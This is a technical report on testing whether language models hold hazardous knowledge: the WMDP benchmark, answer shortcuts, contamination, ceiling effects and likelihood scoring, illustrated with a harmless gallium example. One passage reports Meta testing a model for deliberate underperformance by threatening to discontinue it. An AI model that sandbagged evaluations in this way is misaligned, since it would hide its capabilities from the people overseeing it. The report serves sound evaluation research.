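# Testing whether a pretrained language model knows hazardous facts, however its training text framed them

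## Knowing a fact and being willing to state it

Hazardous-knowledge tests measure whether a language model has learned facts that could help someone do serious harm, for example with a pathogen or malicious software. Developers who remove dangerous documents from the training text want to know whether the model learned the facts anyway. Those who train a model to decline dangerous requests want to know what a user could extract if that training failed. Public tests mostly avoid the dangerous facts themselves and cover proxy knowledge, which means less sensitive facts closely related to the hazardous ones. One example is WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

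Asking a model directly for a hazardous fact is a poor way to test whether it knows the fact, because it may know the fact and decline to state it. The same fact can reach a model through a laboratory manual, a safety warning, a history lesson or a dialogue in which someone refuses to give it. This report uses "knows" as shorthand. In the loosest sense, a model knows a fact if its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) contain information from which a person could recover the fact by some means.

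### How a language model comes to hold facts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a given text. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of alternatives. To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities of each successive token in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, so a researcher can compare the probabilities of a true sentence and a false one without generating any text.

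The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters to make the actual next tokens more probable. The model learns facts through the same procedure as grammar and spelling, and how often a fact occurs strongly affects how well the model learns it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved for a simplified setting that a pretrained model's error rate on patternless facts, such as birthdays, is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of them wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, since these recur constantly.

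Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with the answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both. A chat model is a base model that has gone through post-training, which *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes as shaping the model to be helpful and follow instructions, typically using human ratings. Post-training is also when developers usually teach a model to refuse.

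This second stage seems to change how a model uses its facts more than the facts themselves. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, gave models a false statement, such as that Seattle is in France, and copied in activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads) from a matching true statement about Paris. They recorded where this pushed the model's verdict from "false" towards "true". For Llama-3.1-8B, the base and chat models' maps of these places correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. By contrast, the internal pattern that goes with refusal differed between the two models. Test scores are consistent with this. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that the base version of OLMo-2 7B scored 67.3% on WMDP's biology questions and the instruction-tuned version scored 66.4%. For Gemma-3 4B, the scores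 were 61.0% and 63.9%.

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, as chat models do. In *SafeEvo* (2026), three base models with no post-training refused between 15% and 48% of such requests. One plausible source of these refusals is web text, which contains many examples of people declining to answer. Testing the base model instead of the chat model therefore reduces the problem of refusal but doesn't remove it.

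### Storage, recall, willingness and use

The metal gallium melts at about 30 °C. Four claims about a model and this fact are easy to confuse. The model stores the fact if its parameters encode it in some form. It can recall the fact if an ordinary question is enough to elicit the number. It is willing to state the fact if it gives the number when it could have declined. It can use the fact if it applies it in a task that never mentions melting points, such as explaining why a gallium teaspoon would disappear in hot tea.

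Models often fail to recall facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a direct question about it. They counted a fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were correct. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the direction of the source text and two in reverse, and the model had to pass on all four. The strongest models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly, and 11–12% when allowed to reason first.

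Part of that gap follows from the definitions, since one success establishes storage and recall requires four. But the definitions alone do not predict the pattern of failures. For Gemini-3-Pro, facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages were only 5 points less likely to be stored than facts from popular pages, but stored facts from the rarely visited pages were 21 points less likely to be recalled. Reverse questions (which band played its first gig at this club, when the source names the band first) were harder for nearly every model when it had to produce the answer, but no harder when it could choose from a list.

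Even this storage test relies on the model's output, so a model may fail it on a fact that is still in its parameters. *Inside-Out* (2025) uses the term "hidden knowledge" for cases where some function of a model's internal state ranks right answers above wrong ones more accurately than any measure based on its output. Across three models, the internal measure found more knowledge than the best output-based one, with an average relative gap of 40%.

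A model's willingness to state a fact is separate from whether it knows the fact, and a refusal can hide that knowledge completely. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports an example from SafeLM, a small model that its developers pretrained on text chosen and rewritten for safety. A user asked for a text in Shakespearean style about a trip to Japan, and SafeLM declined on the ground that the style was not appropriate for such a trip. The refusal would read the same whatever SafeLM had learned about Japan or Shakespeare, so nobody could infer from it what the model knew about either.

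A fluent answer can also make a model seem to know a fact it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered a term from statistics, Claude the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek a group-buying scheme. All three were wrong, and none of the replies included "I don't know". Telling a model to answer only if it knows does not reliably prevent this. In an earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

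A model's readiness to answer can therefore vary without any change in what it knows. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable descriptions 38.80% of the time. Llama declined to answer far more often, so it made things up in 30.00% of cases, compared with 58.67% for Gemma.

Use is the hardest of the four to measure and matters most for actual harm. O'Brien and colleagues state that WMDP's biology questions test factual knowledge and not the ability to carry out dangerous work, which may also take skills such as interpreting images or operating software tools. A model can also use a fact it has never learned if a user or a search tool supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology text out of the pretraining data of several models, then tested them on 1,000 questions drawn from the abstracts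 of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A test of stored knowledge therefore covers only one of the routes to misuse.

### One fact in four framings

Framing is the way a text presents a fact, as distinct from the fact itself. The melting point of gallium can appear in training text in at least these forms:

| Framing | Text | Gives the number? |
|---|---|---|
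| Instruction | To cast a gallium figure, warm the metal past its melting point of about 30 °C in a bowl of hot water, then pour it into a mould. | Yes |
| Warning | Do not leave gallium on a sunny windowsill. It melts at about 30 °C, and the spill is hard to clean up. | Yes |
| History lesson | In 1875 the French chemist Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium, a metal that turns liquid at about 30 °C. | Yes |
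| Refusal | A student asks at what temperature gallium melts. The assistant replies that it cannot help with melting metals, explains that hot metal causes burns, and suggests asking a teacher. | No |

A model trained on any of the first three texts has had the chance to learn the number. A model trained only on the refusal has not. It could learn that gallium melts, that people ask about it and that an assistant declines to answer, and no test, however good, would find "30 °C" in it. So a change of framing can also be a change of content. An experimenter who compares a model trained on warnings with a model trained on refusals, and finds that the second knows less, may have discovered only that its text said less. (A refusal can carry the fact if the question does: had the student asked whether gallium really melts at 30 °C, the number would be there.)

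Real training sets raise the same difficulty. In *Safety Pretraining*, the work behind SafeLM, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn harmful web pages into conversations, lessons and refusal dialogues. Under their rules, a refusal should acknowledge the request, decline it clearly, explain what is wrong with it, offer an alternative where suitable and stay respectful. None of the rules calls for stating the fact at issue. They also derived a set of moral lessons from the refusal dialogues, and these lessons are unlikely to contain facts that the dialogues left out.

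Rewriting can lose facts even when the aim is to keep them. Maini and colleagues print an example in which a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, is rewritten as a conversation between a parent and a child. The conversation opens with a postcard "from a long time ago". It gives much more moral context than the original, but the year and the city are missing from the printed portion, which breaks off before the conversation ends. An experimenter therefore has to check that each version of a text contains the fact before comparing the models trained on them, although one example cannot show how common such losses are.

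### What a framing-invariant test would be

The result of a framing-invariant test depends on whether the model holds a fact, not on how the training text presented it. Suppose model A was trained on the instruction containing the melting point of gallium, and model B on the warning containing it. The test should give the same result for both models if both hold the fact, and different results if only A does.

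No real test fully meets this standard, because every test has its own wording. The unfinished sentence "Gallium has a melting point of about" shares a phrase with the instruction in the table, which gives model A an advantage unrelated to how firmly it has learned the fact. The question "At what temperature does gallium melt?" closely resembles the student's question in the refusal dialogue. A model trained on many such dialogues might well continue with a refusal even if it had learned the number elsewhere, because refusals tend to follow such questions in its training text.

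How large is the effect? Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 simple facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, through 105 saved stages of the training of OLMo-3-7B. They tested each fact in six formats, among them open questions, fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice and true-or-false. If a model kept one copy of each fact and consulted it for every format, a fact should become available in a format as soon as two conditions hold: the model can already retrieve the fact in some other format, and it can handle the new format in general. In symbols, with *E*(*f*, *t*) for the training stage at which fact *f* first becomes retrievable in format *t*,

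*E*(*f*, *t*) ≤ max( *E*(*f*, any other format), *E*(*t* in general) ).

The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 fact–format pairs that could test it, and for 50.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model. The rate varied with how strictly "retrievable" was defined, but never fell below a third. Elhelo and colleagues also found small sets of internal components whose removal damaged a fact in one format but left it nearly intact in the others. Facts that emerged in formats where the model has to produce the answer generally carried over to other formats, while facts that emerged in formats where it only chooses an answer often did not.

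Calderon and colleagues got a more reassuring result on the narrower question of whether rewording matters. In 104 statistical tests across 13 models, they found no significant difference between questions that stuck closely to the wording of the Wikipedia source and natural rephrasings of them. The two findings are compatible, since rewording a question within one format seems to lower scores only a little, at least for encyclopedic facts, whereas changing the format or direction of the question can lower them a lot. Neither team varied the framing of the training text, so their results are only indirect evidence about manuals and warnings, but they show that the form of a test matters enough that a single form cannot be trusted.

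Wording also affects how often models answer as if they know something they don't. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested six widely used models on more than 60,000 plausible but invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". The models treated these as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, but supplied an explanation 33.4% of the time when the question assumed they existed by asking what they meant.

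### Why compliance rates cannot settle the matter

Safety research often reports the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. For SafeLM and its relatives, Maini and colleagues report a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%. That is a substantial change in behaviour, which was their aim, but it does not show what the models know. A model can give the same refusal whether it has lost a fact or learned to withhold it, and a model that complies may state the real fact or make one up. Many harmful requests, such as those for an insult or a threatening letter, require no special knowledge.

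Compliance also depends heavily on the developer's post-training recipe. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful prompts, and refusal rates varied widely among the other chat models. The researchers could not determine what caused the differences because the companies do not publish their recipes. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the training text, from propensities, such as a readiness to comply or to use toxic language, which need no precise information. They suspect that deleting text works much better against knowledge than against propensities. When they measured compliance, their grader scored whether an answer was correct and specific as well as whether the model refused. This separates competent answers from incompetent ones, but it does not measure what a model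 knows when it refuses.

Tests of the knowledge itself can intervene at different points between the training text and the written answer. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides this path into four stages: training text, internal activations, next-token probabilities and output. In OLMo 2 models, whose training text is public, it found that rare facts were 84% separable in the activations, but the models expressed them correctly only 54% of the time. These percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not give the share of facts lost, but they do show that the result depends on which stage is tested.

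The published methods fall into four kinds. Multiple-choice tests give the model a question with a short list of answers and count how often it picks the right one. Likelihood tests compare the probabilities that a model, usually a base model, gives to different answers or sentences, without showing it a list of options. Open-ended tests have the model write its own answer, often after elicitation, which means any prompting, examples or further training intended to bring out what a plain question misses. Linear probing trains a simple classifier on the model's activations to see whether the classifier can tell true statements from false ones, without requiring the model to answer a question.

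## Multiple-choice tests and their shortcuts

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is a widely used multiple-choice test for hazardous knowledge. It takes little compute to run, and its scores are easy to compare across models, but a model can answer some questions correctly without knowing the facts.

### The making of WMDP

Before 2024, most tests of hazardous knowledge were private to the organisations that ran them, and each covered a narrow set of dangers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public set of questions, written by academics and technical consultants in the three fields at a total cost of more than $200,000. The first release, which the Center for AI Safety announced under the same title, had 4,157 questions, and the version in the paper has 3,668.

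The writers worked from threat models, which set out the steps an attacker must complete, and asked what an attacker would need to know for each step. In cybersecurity, the steps run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking into it. In biology, they follow a cycle of planning, design, building and testing, and in chemistry they run from obtaining materials to deployment. The writers focused on knowledge that mainly helps attackers and left out most defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, because they expected developers to use the benchmark to decide what to remove from models.

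A public list of dangerous questions would help attackers, so the writers looked for proxy facts that come before the hazardous knowledge, are closely related to it, or form a component of it. If the secret were a croissant recipe, they might have asked about ordinary bread dough, puff pastry, or how to keep butter cold.

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. The team immediately dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Most of the experts' concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged whether each question in those fields was sensitive. The team also worked with outside lawyers to check the set against US export controls.

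The finished benchmark has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A typical biology question asks what a study found, what a laboratory technique is for or which mechanism explains a result. The largest group in chemistry, with 127 questions, covers the general properties of substances, and smaller groups cover how people make, purify and analyse them. Many of the cybersecurity questions require the model to work something out. About 600 ask it to review a function in a program or take apart a packet of network data. A model can answer these without having seen the code or packet before, so the cybersecurity score reflects skill as well as stored facts.

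Li and colleagues tested whether the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge. As a private test, they used 122 biology questions they had removed during the sensitivity checks. They gave both sets to Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, before and after an unlearning procedure that cut its score on the public biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. Both times, the model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones.

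This supports the proxy only weakly. The evidence comes from one model in two states and covers only biology. The private questions also came from the same project and had the same format, so any giveaway in how the writers phrased their answers would have raised both scores. The comparison is only between two sets of questions, so it doesn't show how either score relates to what someone could do with the model's help. Li and colleagues accept this last limit, arguing that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a series of working steps.

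### Scoring by option letter

WMDP's standard scoring method prompts the model with a question and four options labelled A to D, followed by a cue for the answer. The software then reads the probability the model gives each letter as the next token, and counts the most probable of the four as the model's choice. The model doesn't have to write anything.

A harmless question in this format might ask at what temperature gallium melts and offer −39 °C (A), 30 °C (B), 232 °C (C) and 1,085 °C (D). The wrong options are the melting points of mercury, tin and copper. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 9% to A, 30% to B, 8% to C and 3% to D. The software records B, which is correct, even though the model put half of its probability on tokens that are not option letters.

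Small changes in the layout of a prompt can change a model's score, so Li and colleagues used a public program, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, to give every model the same layout. A base model might also score badly because its training text contained few multiple-choice questions. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took a 6.9-billion-parameter model that they had pretrained on unfiltered text and trained it further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that touched on sensitive biology. Its score on a hard subset of WMDP's biology questions rose only from 43.55% to 45.62%. The text used late in its pretraining already included many exam-style questions, though, so the gain could be larger for a model trained on web pages alone.

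Blind guessing among four options gives an expected score of 25%, the chance level. Any actual score also carries sampling error, because the questions are only a sample of those that the writers could have asked. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ),

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. A blind guesser will therefore usually land within 2.4 points of 25% on the biology questions and within 1.9 points on cybersecurity. On chemistry, with only 408 questions, the margin is 4.2 points. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, gives similar intervals: about ±2 points for biology and cybersecurity and between ±4 and ±5 for chemistry. The coding model scored 64.6% on chemistry and a rival, Qwen3-Coder, scored 65.9%, a difference far too small to show which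 of them knows more.

Researchers who try to remove knowledge from a model want to know how much of it is left. Dividing the new score by the old one gives a misleading answer, because even a model that knows nothing scores 25%. The above-chance share corrects for this:

above-chance share = (*s*<sub>changed</sub> − *c*) / (*s*<sub>unchanged</sub> − *c*),

where *s* is a model's score and *c* is the chance level. If a model's score falls from 65% to 45%, the share is 20/40, or 50%, whereas the plain ratio of the scores is 69%.

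The formula assumes that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is then *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. Dividing the changed model's *k* by the unchanged model's *k* cancels the 0.75 and leaves the above-chance share. Under these assumptions, that share is the number of answers the changed model knows as a fraction of the number the unchanged model knows. The assumption of blind guessing is weak, because a model that doesn't know an answer can often do better than chance.

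### Forced choice and refusal

Scoring by option letter largely removes the problem of refusal. In the gallium example, half of the probability went to tokens other than A, B, C and D. Even if all of that half had gone to the opening words of a refusal, the model would still have got credit for B. Refusal training could affect the result only by changing which of the four letters ranks highest. The base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2 7B score nearly the same, which suggests that post-training usually has little effect on that ranking.

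Companies do not always let outsiders see a chat model's token probabilities, so testers often have the model write its answer. One such version of the test is *WMDP* in Inspect Evals, a collection maintained by the UK AI Security Institute. It tells the model to reply with only a letter, then computes the share of correct answers. A refusal counts as a wrong answer because it contains no correct letter, so the score again depends partly on the model's willingness to answer.

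Chat models seem to refuse few of these questions. In its May 2026 report on Code World Model, Meta found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused about eight of the biology questions (0.6%) and about seven of the chemistry questions (1.7%). The other three models refused none. Even if gpt-oss-120b had answered all eight biology questions correctly, its biology score would have risen only from 86.3% to 86.9%. Two of the models occasionally gave an answer in the wrong format, so Meta used another language model to extract the letter they had chosen.

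Another approach, used in Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) for a later and much stronger model, is to remove refusals and occasional errors before computing the final scores. This gives a better estimate of knowledge than counting refusals as mistakes, as long as there are few refusals. If a model refused many questions, mostly the harder ones, its score on the rest would be too high.

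Muse Spark Contemplating scored 90.3% on WMDP's biology questions. It also scored 95.4% on BioTIER, which measures how reliably a model refuses hazardous requests, so open requests alone would have revealed very little of what it knew.

Forcing a model to choose an answer does not rule out that it picks wrong ones on purpose. Meta looked for this, in part by threatening to discontinue the model. The model refused significantly more often under this pressure, but its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed about the same. Meta concluded that there was not enough evidence of deliberate underperformance to require action.

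### Finding the answer without the question

Suppose a question asks why a gallium teaspoon disappears in hot tea. The options are that it dissolves, that it burns, that it evaporates, and that it melts because gallium turns liquid at about 30 °C and tea is much hotter. Someone who has never heard of gallium would probably choose the last option, because it is the longest and the only one that gives a reason. Shortcuts like these probably arise because a right answer often needs detail to be strictly true, while a wrong answer can be short.

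WMDP's biology questions contain many shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, which requires no knowledge of biology or even a language model. When they later had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a new set of biology questions, they told it to try not to make the right answer the longest.

To look for shortcuts of every kind, they used a choice-only test, which shows the model the four options but not the question. If the options gave nothing away, models should score about 25%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three models were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.81%). That number would be about 20 if they were guessing at random, and about 180 if they had these accuracies but their successes were unrelated. The much larger overlap means the models were mostly responding to something in the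 options.

O'Brien and colleagues dropped these 405 questions and called the remaining 868 the robust subset. They also made a version of the biology test that never shows the model the list of options, so the model can't compare them. The table gives their results for several open models.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
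| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04% | 79.51% | 52.42% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.32% | 86.67% | 58.29% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.60% | 87.16% | 61.41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 89.14% | 64.63% |

Every model scores far higher on the shortcut questions, with a gap of 30 points for the unfiltered model. Each model scores 8 to 10 points lower on the robust subset than on the full set, but the ranking stays the same. The full benchmark therefore works about as well as the robust subset for ranking models as different as these.

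Shortcuts distort the above-chance share much more. A model that knew no biology but scored 46% by always picking the longest option would appear to have kept (46 − 25)/(52.79 − 25), or 76%, of the unfiltered model's knowledge. An experimenter who had removed every relevant fact from a model could conclude from such a score that the removal had mostly failed.

A model can also succeed on a choice-only test because it knows the subject. A chemist who saw only the four options about the teaspoon could guess the question and use their knowledge to choose the right answer. If this happened often with WMDP, the 405 questions would still partly test knowledge.

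O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models on filtered text. If the shortcut questions needed no knowledge of biology, two of these models should have done as well on them as the unfiltered model, which scored 73.33%. They scored 49.14% and 56.79%, which is 17 to 24 points lower, compared with about 9 points lower on the robust subset. The shortcut questions, which the robust subset leaves out, evidently did measure quite a lot of knowledge.

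Both explanations seem partly right. The filtered models still scored about twice chance on the shortcut questions, which suggests that cues in the options helped them, although some of the relevant biology may have passed through the filter. The robust subset is therefore harder both because its options contain fewer cues and because it excludes many questions that a well-informed model would find easy. So the drop of 8 to 10 points in the table probably overstates how much the shortcuts alone had raised the scores.

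The robust subset is not entirely free of shortcuts either. A question stayed in if at least one of the three models got it wrong from the options alone. Subtracting the 405 questions that all three got right from each model's total gives an average choice-only score of about 30% on the remaining 868. Random guessing would average about 24% after the same selection. The difference is small, but it was measured on the same models used to select the questions, and a different model might be able to use cues that all three missed.

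### Questions that leak into the training text

WMDP has been public since March 2024, so later models may have been trained on its questions and answers, which researchers call contamination. A contaminated model may have memorized only which answer goes with each question, so a correct answer doesn't show that it knows the fact.

Li and colleagues drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers that models had probably seen. They list this as a limitation, because a model that has memorised a finding may do as well as one that understands it. This matters less for a test of stored facts, which should also detect memorised findings. But the questions favour a model that learned a fact from the original paper, in wording close to that of the question, over one that learned it from a warning or a news report.

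Contamination is unlikely to explain all of the choice-only results. O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 because its developers say its training text ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP's release. It had the highest choice-only score of the three models.

Estimates of how much contamination raises scores are rough and mostly cover the best-known benchmarks. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, examined MMLU, a public benchmark of four-option questions on 57 subjects. A web search found text that included the right answer and much of the question's wording for 13.8% of 513 sampled questions. They also had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions so that each referred to its main subject only indirectly. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 54.5% on the rewritten ones.

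The 7-point fall is weak evidence of contamination, because an indirect question is harder to follow even for a reader who has never seen the original. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, lost no accuracy on them. Another of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, got only 29.2% right on the original wording, which is so low for a strong model that it was probably run or scored incorrectly.

In a more direct check, Reddy M and Karmakar also hid one of the wrong options, told the model which option was right and asked it to fill in the missing text. A model can sometimes guess a wrong option, for example when the options are a series of numbers, but it should rarely reproduce one word for word unless it has seen the question. Five of the six models reproduced the hidden option word for word for between 13% and 21% of the questions, and the sixth, DeepSeek-R1, did so for none. The same check would work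 on WMDP. Experimenters who train their own models can more simply search their training text for the questions.

### Questions that the companion corpus does not answer

Li and colleagues released WMDP with collections of documents for researchers trying to remove knowledge from a model. The biology collection includes the papers from which the question writers drew their questions. The cybersecurity collection is less closely tied to the questions. The team searched the software site GitHub for passages on the same topics, then had a language model pick out the most relevant. A model that has never read the cybersecurity collection may therefore still pass the cybersecurity part of the test.

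In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap by taking words of seven or more characters from each correct answer, leaving out very common ones, and checking whether any appeared anywhere in the matching collection. They found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

Hu and colleagues examined the first five cybersecurity matches and judged only one to be a real overlap in knowledge. In one of the others, the shared word appeared in the collection only in web addresses for a router manufacturer's downloads. Another question required the model to work out what a short program would print, which it could not have learned from any document. From this they estimated that a model could learn the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions from the collection.

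That estimate is very uncertain because, with a sample of five, the true rate of real matches could be anywhere from almost zero to about 70%. Applying the observed rate of one in five to 46.1% gives 9%, slightly below their own range. The keyword method can also miss real overlaps, because an answer of only short words or numbers can never produce a match. Hu and colleagues inspected no biology matches. Some of those must also be accidental, since a common technical word is likely to appear somewhere in 24,453 papers, but the biology collection at least contains sources of the questions.

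The mismatch affects any experiment that changes a model's training text. Suppose an experimenter rewrites all the cybersecurity documents as warnings and finds that the WMDP score stays the same. The model might have learned the facts equally well from warnings, or the questions might never have depended on those documents. If the score falls sharply after an attempt to remove the documents' content, the cause may be damage to the model's general ability to read code. Before drawing a conclusion, the experimenter needs to know which questions the model could have answered from the changed text.

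### Scores near the ceiling

The scores in this table are percentages. The 2024 results come from Li and colleagues, the May 2026 results from Meta's report on Code World Model, and the June 2026 results from Meta's report on Muse Spark Contemplating.

| Model | Date of report | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 2024 | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 82.2 | 55.3 | 64.7 |
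| Code World Model | May 2026 | 78.1 | 63.6 | 64.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | May 2026 | 86.3 | 61.4 | 73.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | May 2026 | 86.4 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | June 2026 | 88.7 | 91.0 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | June 2026 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 85.6 |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | June 2026 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 87.2 |

For comparison, Meta cites a score of about 60% for human experts on a subset of the questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* also shows AI systems overtaking experts on other tests. The systems mostly trailed experts in early 2023 but have since clearly beaten them, and they approach perfect scores on most of the public biology benchmarks it covers.

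Cybersecurity scores have risen the most, from GPT-4's 55.3% to about 91%. Some of the rise may come from better reasoning rather than more facts, because recent models can work through code at length before answering. But reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, since gpt-oss-120b also reasoned at length and scored only 61.4%. The test methods also differ, as the 2024 scores come from a direct choice of letter, while Meta allowed answers of up to 65,536 tokens.

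Many models still score well below the ceiling. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), a group of models got between 58.6% and 78.2% on all 408 chemistry questions, using likelihood scoring.

WMDP no longer separates the strongest models. The biology scores in Meta's June report run from 88.4% to 90.3%, a spread about as large as the sampling error on a single score. Harder tests also measure progress that WMDP doesn't. Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark Contemplating are only 4 points apart on WMDP's biology questions, but they scored 27.3% and 51.9% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory experiments and can have several correct options per question. Li and colleagues suggested that a WMDP score above some threshold could trigger closer testing by experts. Every leading model would now exceed any sensible threshold, so a threshold would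 no longer help to decide which of them to examine.

A test near its ceiling can still detect a loss of knowledge. If a model's score falls from 90% to 40% after its developers try to remove what it knows, the model has clearly changed, but the score alone does not show whether it has lost the facts or become worse at answering questions.

The small base models that researchers can afford to train from scratch have the opposite problem, because they start close to chance. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 43.20% on the robust subset, only 18 points above guessing. The subset has 868 questions, so a changed model's score has an error of about ±3 points, or about ±17 percentage points in the share of those 18 points that it keeps. If a rewritten training text appeared to leave half of the model's knowledge in place, the true figure could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

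## Likelihood tests on base models

A small base model can learn a fact and still fail a four-option question about it, because picking the letter that stands for an answer is a separate skill that takes a lot of training. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, tracked a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B-0424, through pretraining. For about the first 400 billion tokens, its letter choices on MMLU were no better than guessing, but it scored above chance on a cloze test, which measures the probability the model assigns to the wording of each answer, without showing it the list of options.

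A cloze test needs no written reply, so it works on a base model that would continue a question with another question. Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, add that written answers depend on how the software picks tokens and can vary from run to run, while the probabilities behind them stay fixed. Estimating those probabilities from written answers would also be very slow. An answer with a probability of 5% appears about once in 20 attempts, but a particular sentence with a probability of one in a billion would take about a billion attempts to appear once.

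### How a cloze test works

The software gives the model a question, followed by a cue such as "Answer:" and one candidate answer. It then reads the probability the model assigns to each token of the candidate, given everything before that token. It repeats this for each of the other candidates.

Instead of multiplying these probabilities, the software adds their logarithms, which gives the same ranking and avoids extremely small numbers. The sum is the candidate's log-likelihood:

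log *P*(*a* | *q*) = log *P*(*a*<sub>1</sub> | *q*) + log *P*(*a*<sub>2</sub> | *q*, *a*<sub>1</sub>) + … + log *P*(*a*<sub>*n*</sub> | *q*, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*n*−1</sub>),

where *q* is the question with its cue and *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>*n*</sub> are the tokens of the answer. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so a score closer to zero means a more probable answer.

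Suppose the question is which metal melts at about 30 °C, and the candidates are gallium and iron. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "gallium" into "gall" and "ium". In this invented example, the model assigns these tokens log-probabilities of −2.9 and −0.1, a total of −3.0. "Iron" is a single token with a log-probability of −2.4. The totals correspond to probabilities of 5.0% for gallium and 9.1% for iron, so choosing the candidate with the higher total gives the wrong answer, iron.

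Length is part of the reason, because each extra token usually lowers an answer's total. Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives gallium an average of −1.5 and leaves iron at −2.4, so gallium scores higher.

Averaging introduces its own bias. Once "gall" has appeared, "ium" is nearly certain, so it pulls the average towards zero even though its predictability has nothing to do with melting points. The average also depends on the tokenizer. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* that different tokenizers can cut the same text into very different numbers of tokens. If a second model gave "gallium" the same probability, a total of −3.0, but its tokenizer kept the word whole, the average would also be −3.0 and iron would score higher.

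Dividing by the number of characters avoids this problem. Gu and colleagues count the space before the answer as a character, so gallium has eight and iron has five. The scores are then −0.38 for gallium and −0.48 for iron, and gallium scores higher with either tokenizer.

### Answers that are probable in any context

"Iron" has another advantage in this example, because it is a common word that a model might expect after almost any question about metals. A further correction measures how much the question raises the probability of each answer:

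corrected score = log *P*(*a* | *q*) − log *P*(*a* | *u*),

where *u* is a neutral text, such as "Answer:" with no question before it. Suppose that after the neutral text the model gives iron −5.0 and gallium −9.0. Iron's corrected score is 2.6 and gallium's is 6.0, which means that the question made iron about 13 times more probable and gallium about 400 times. Statisticians call this quantity pointwise mutual information.

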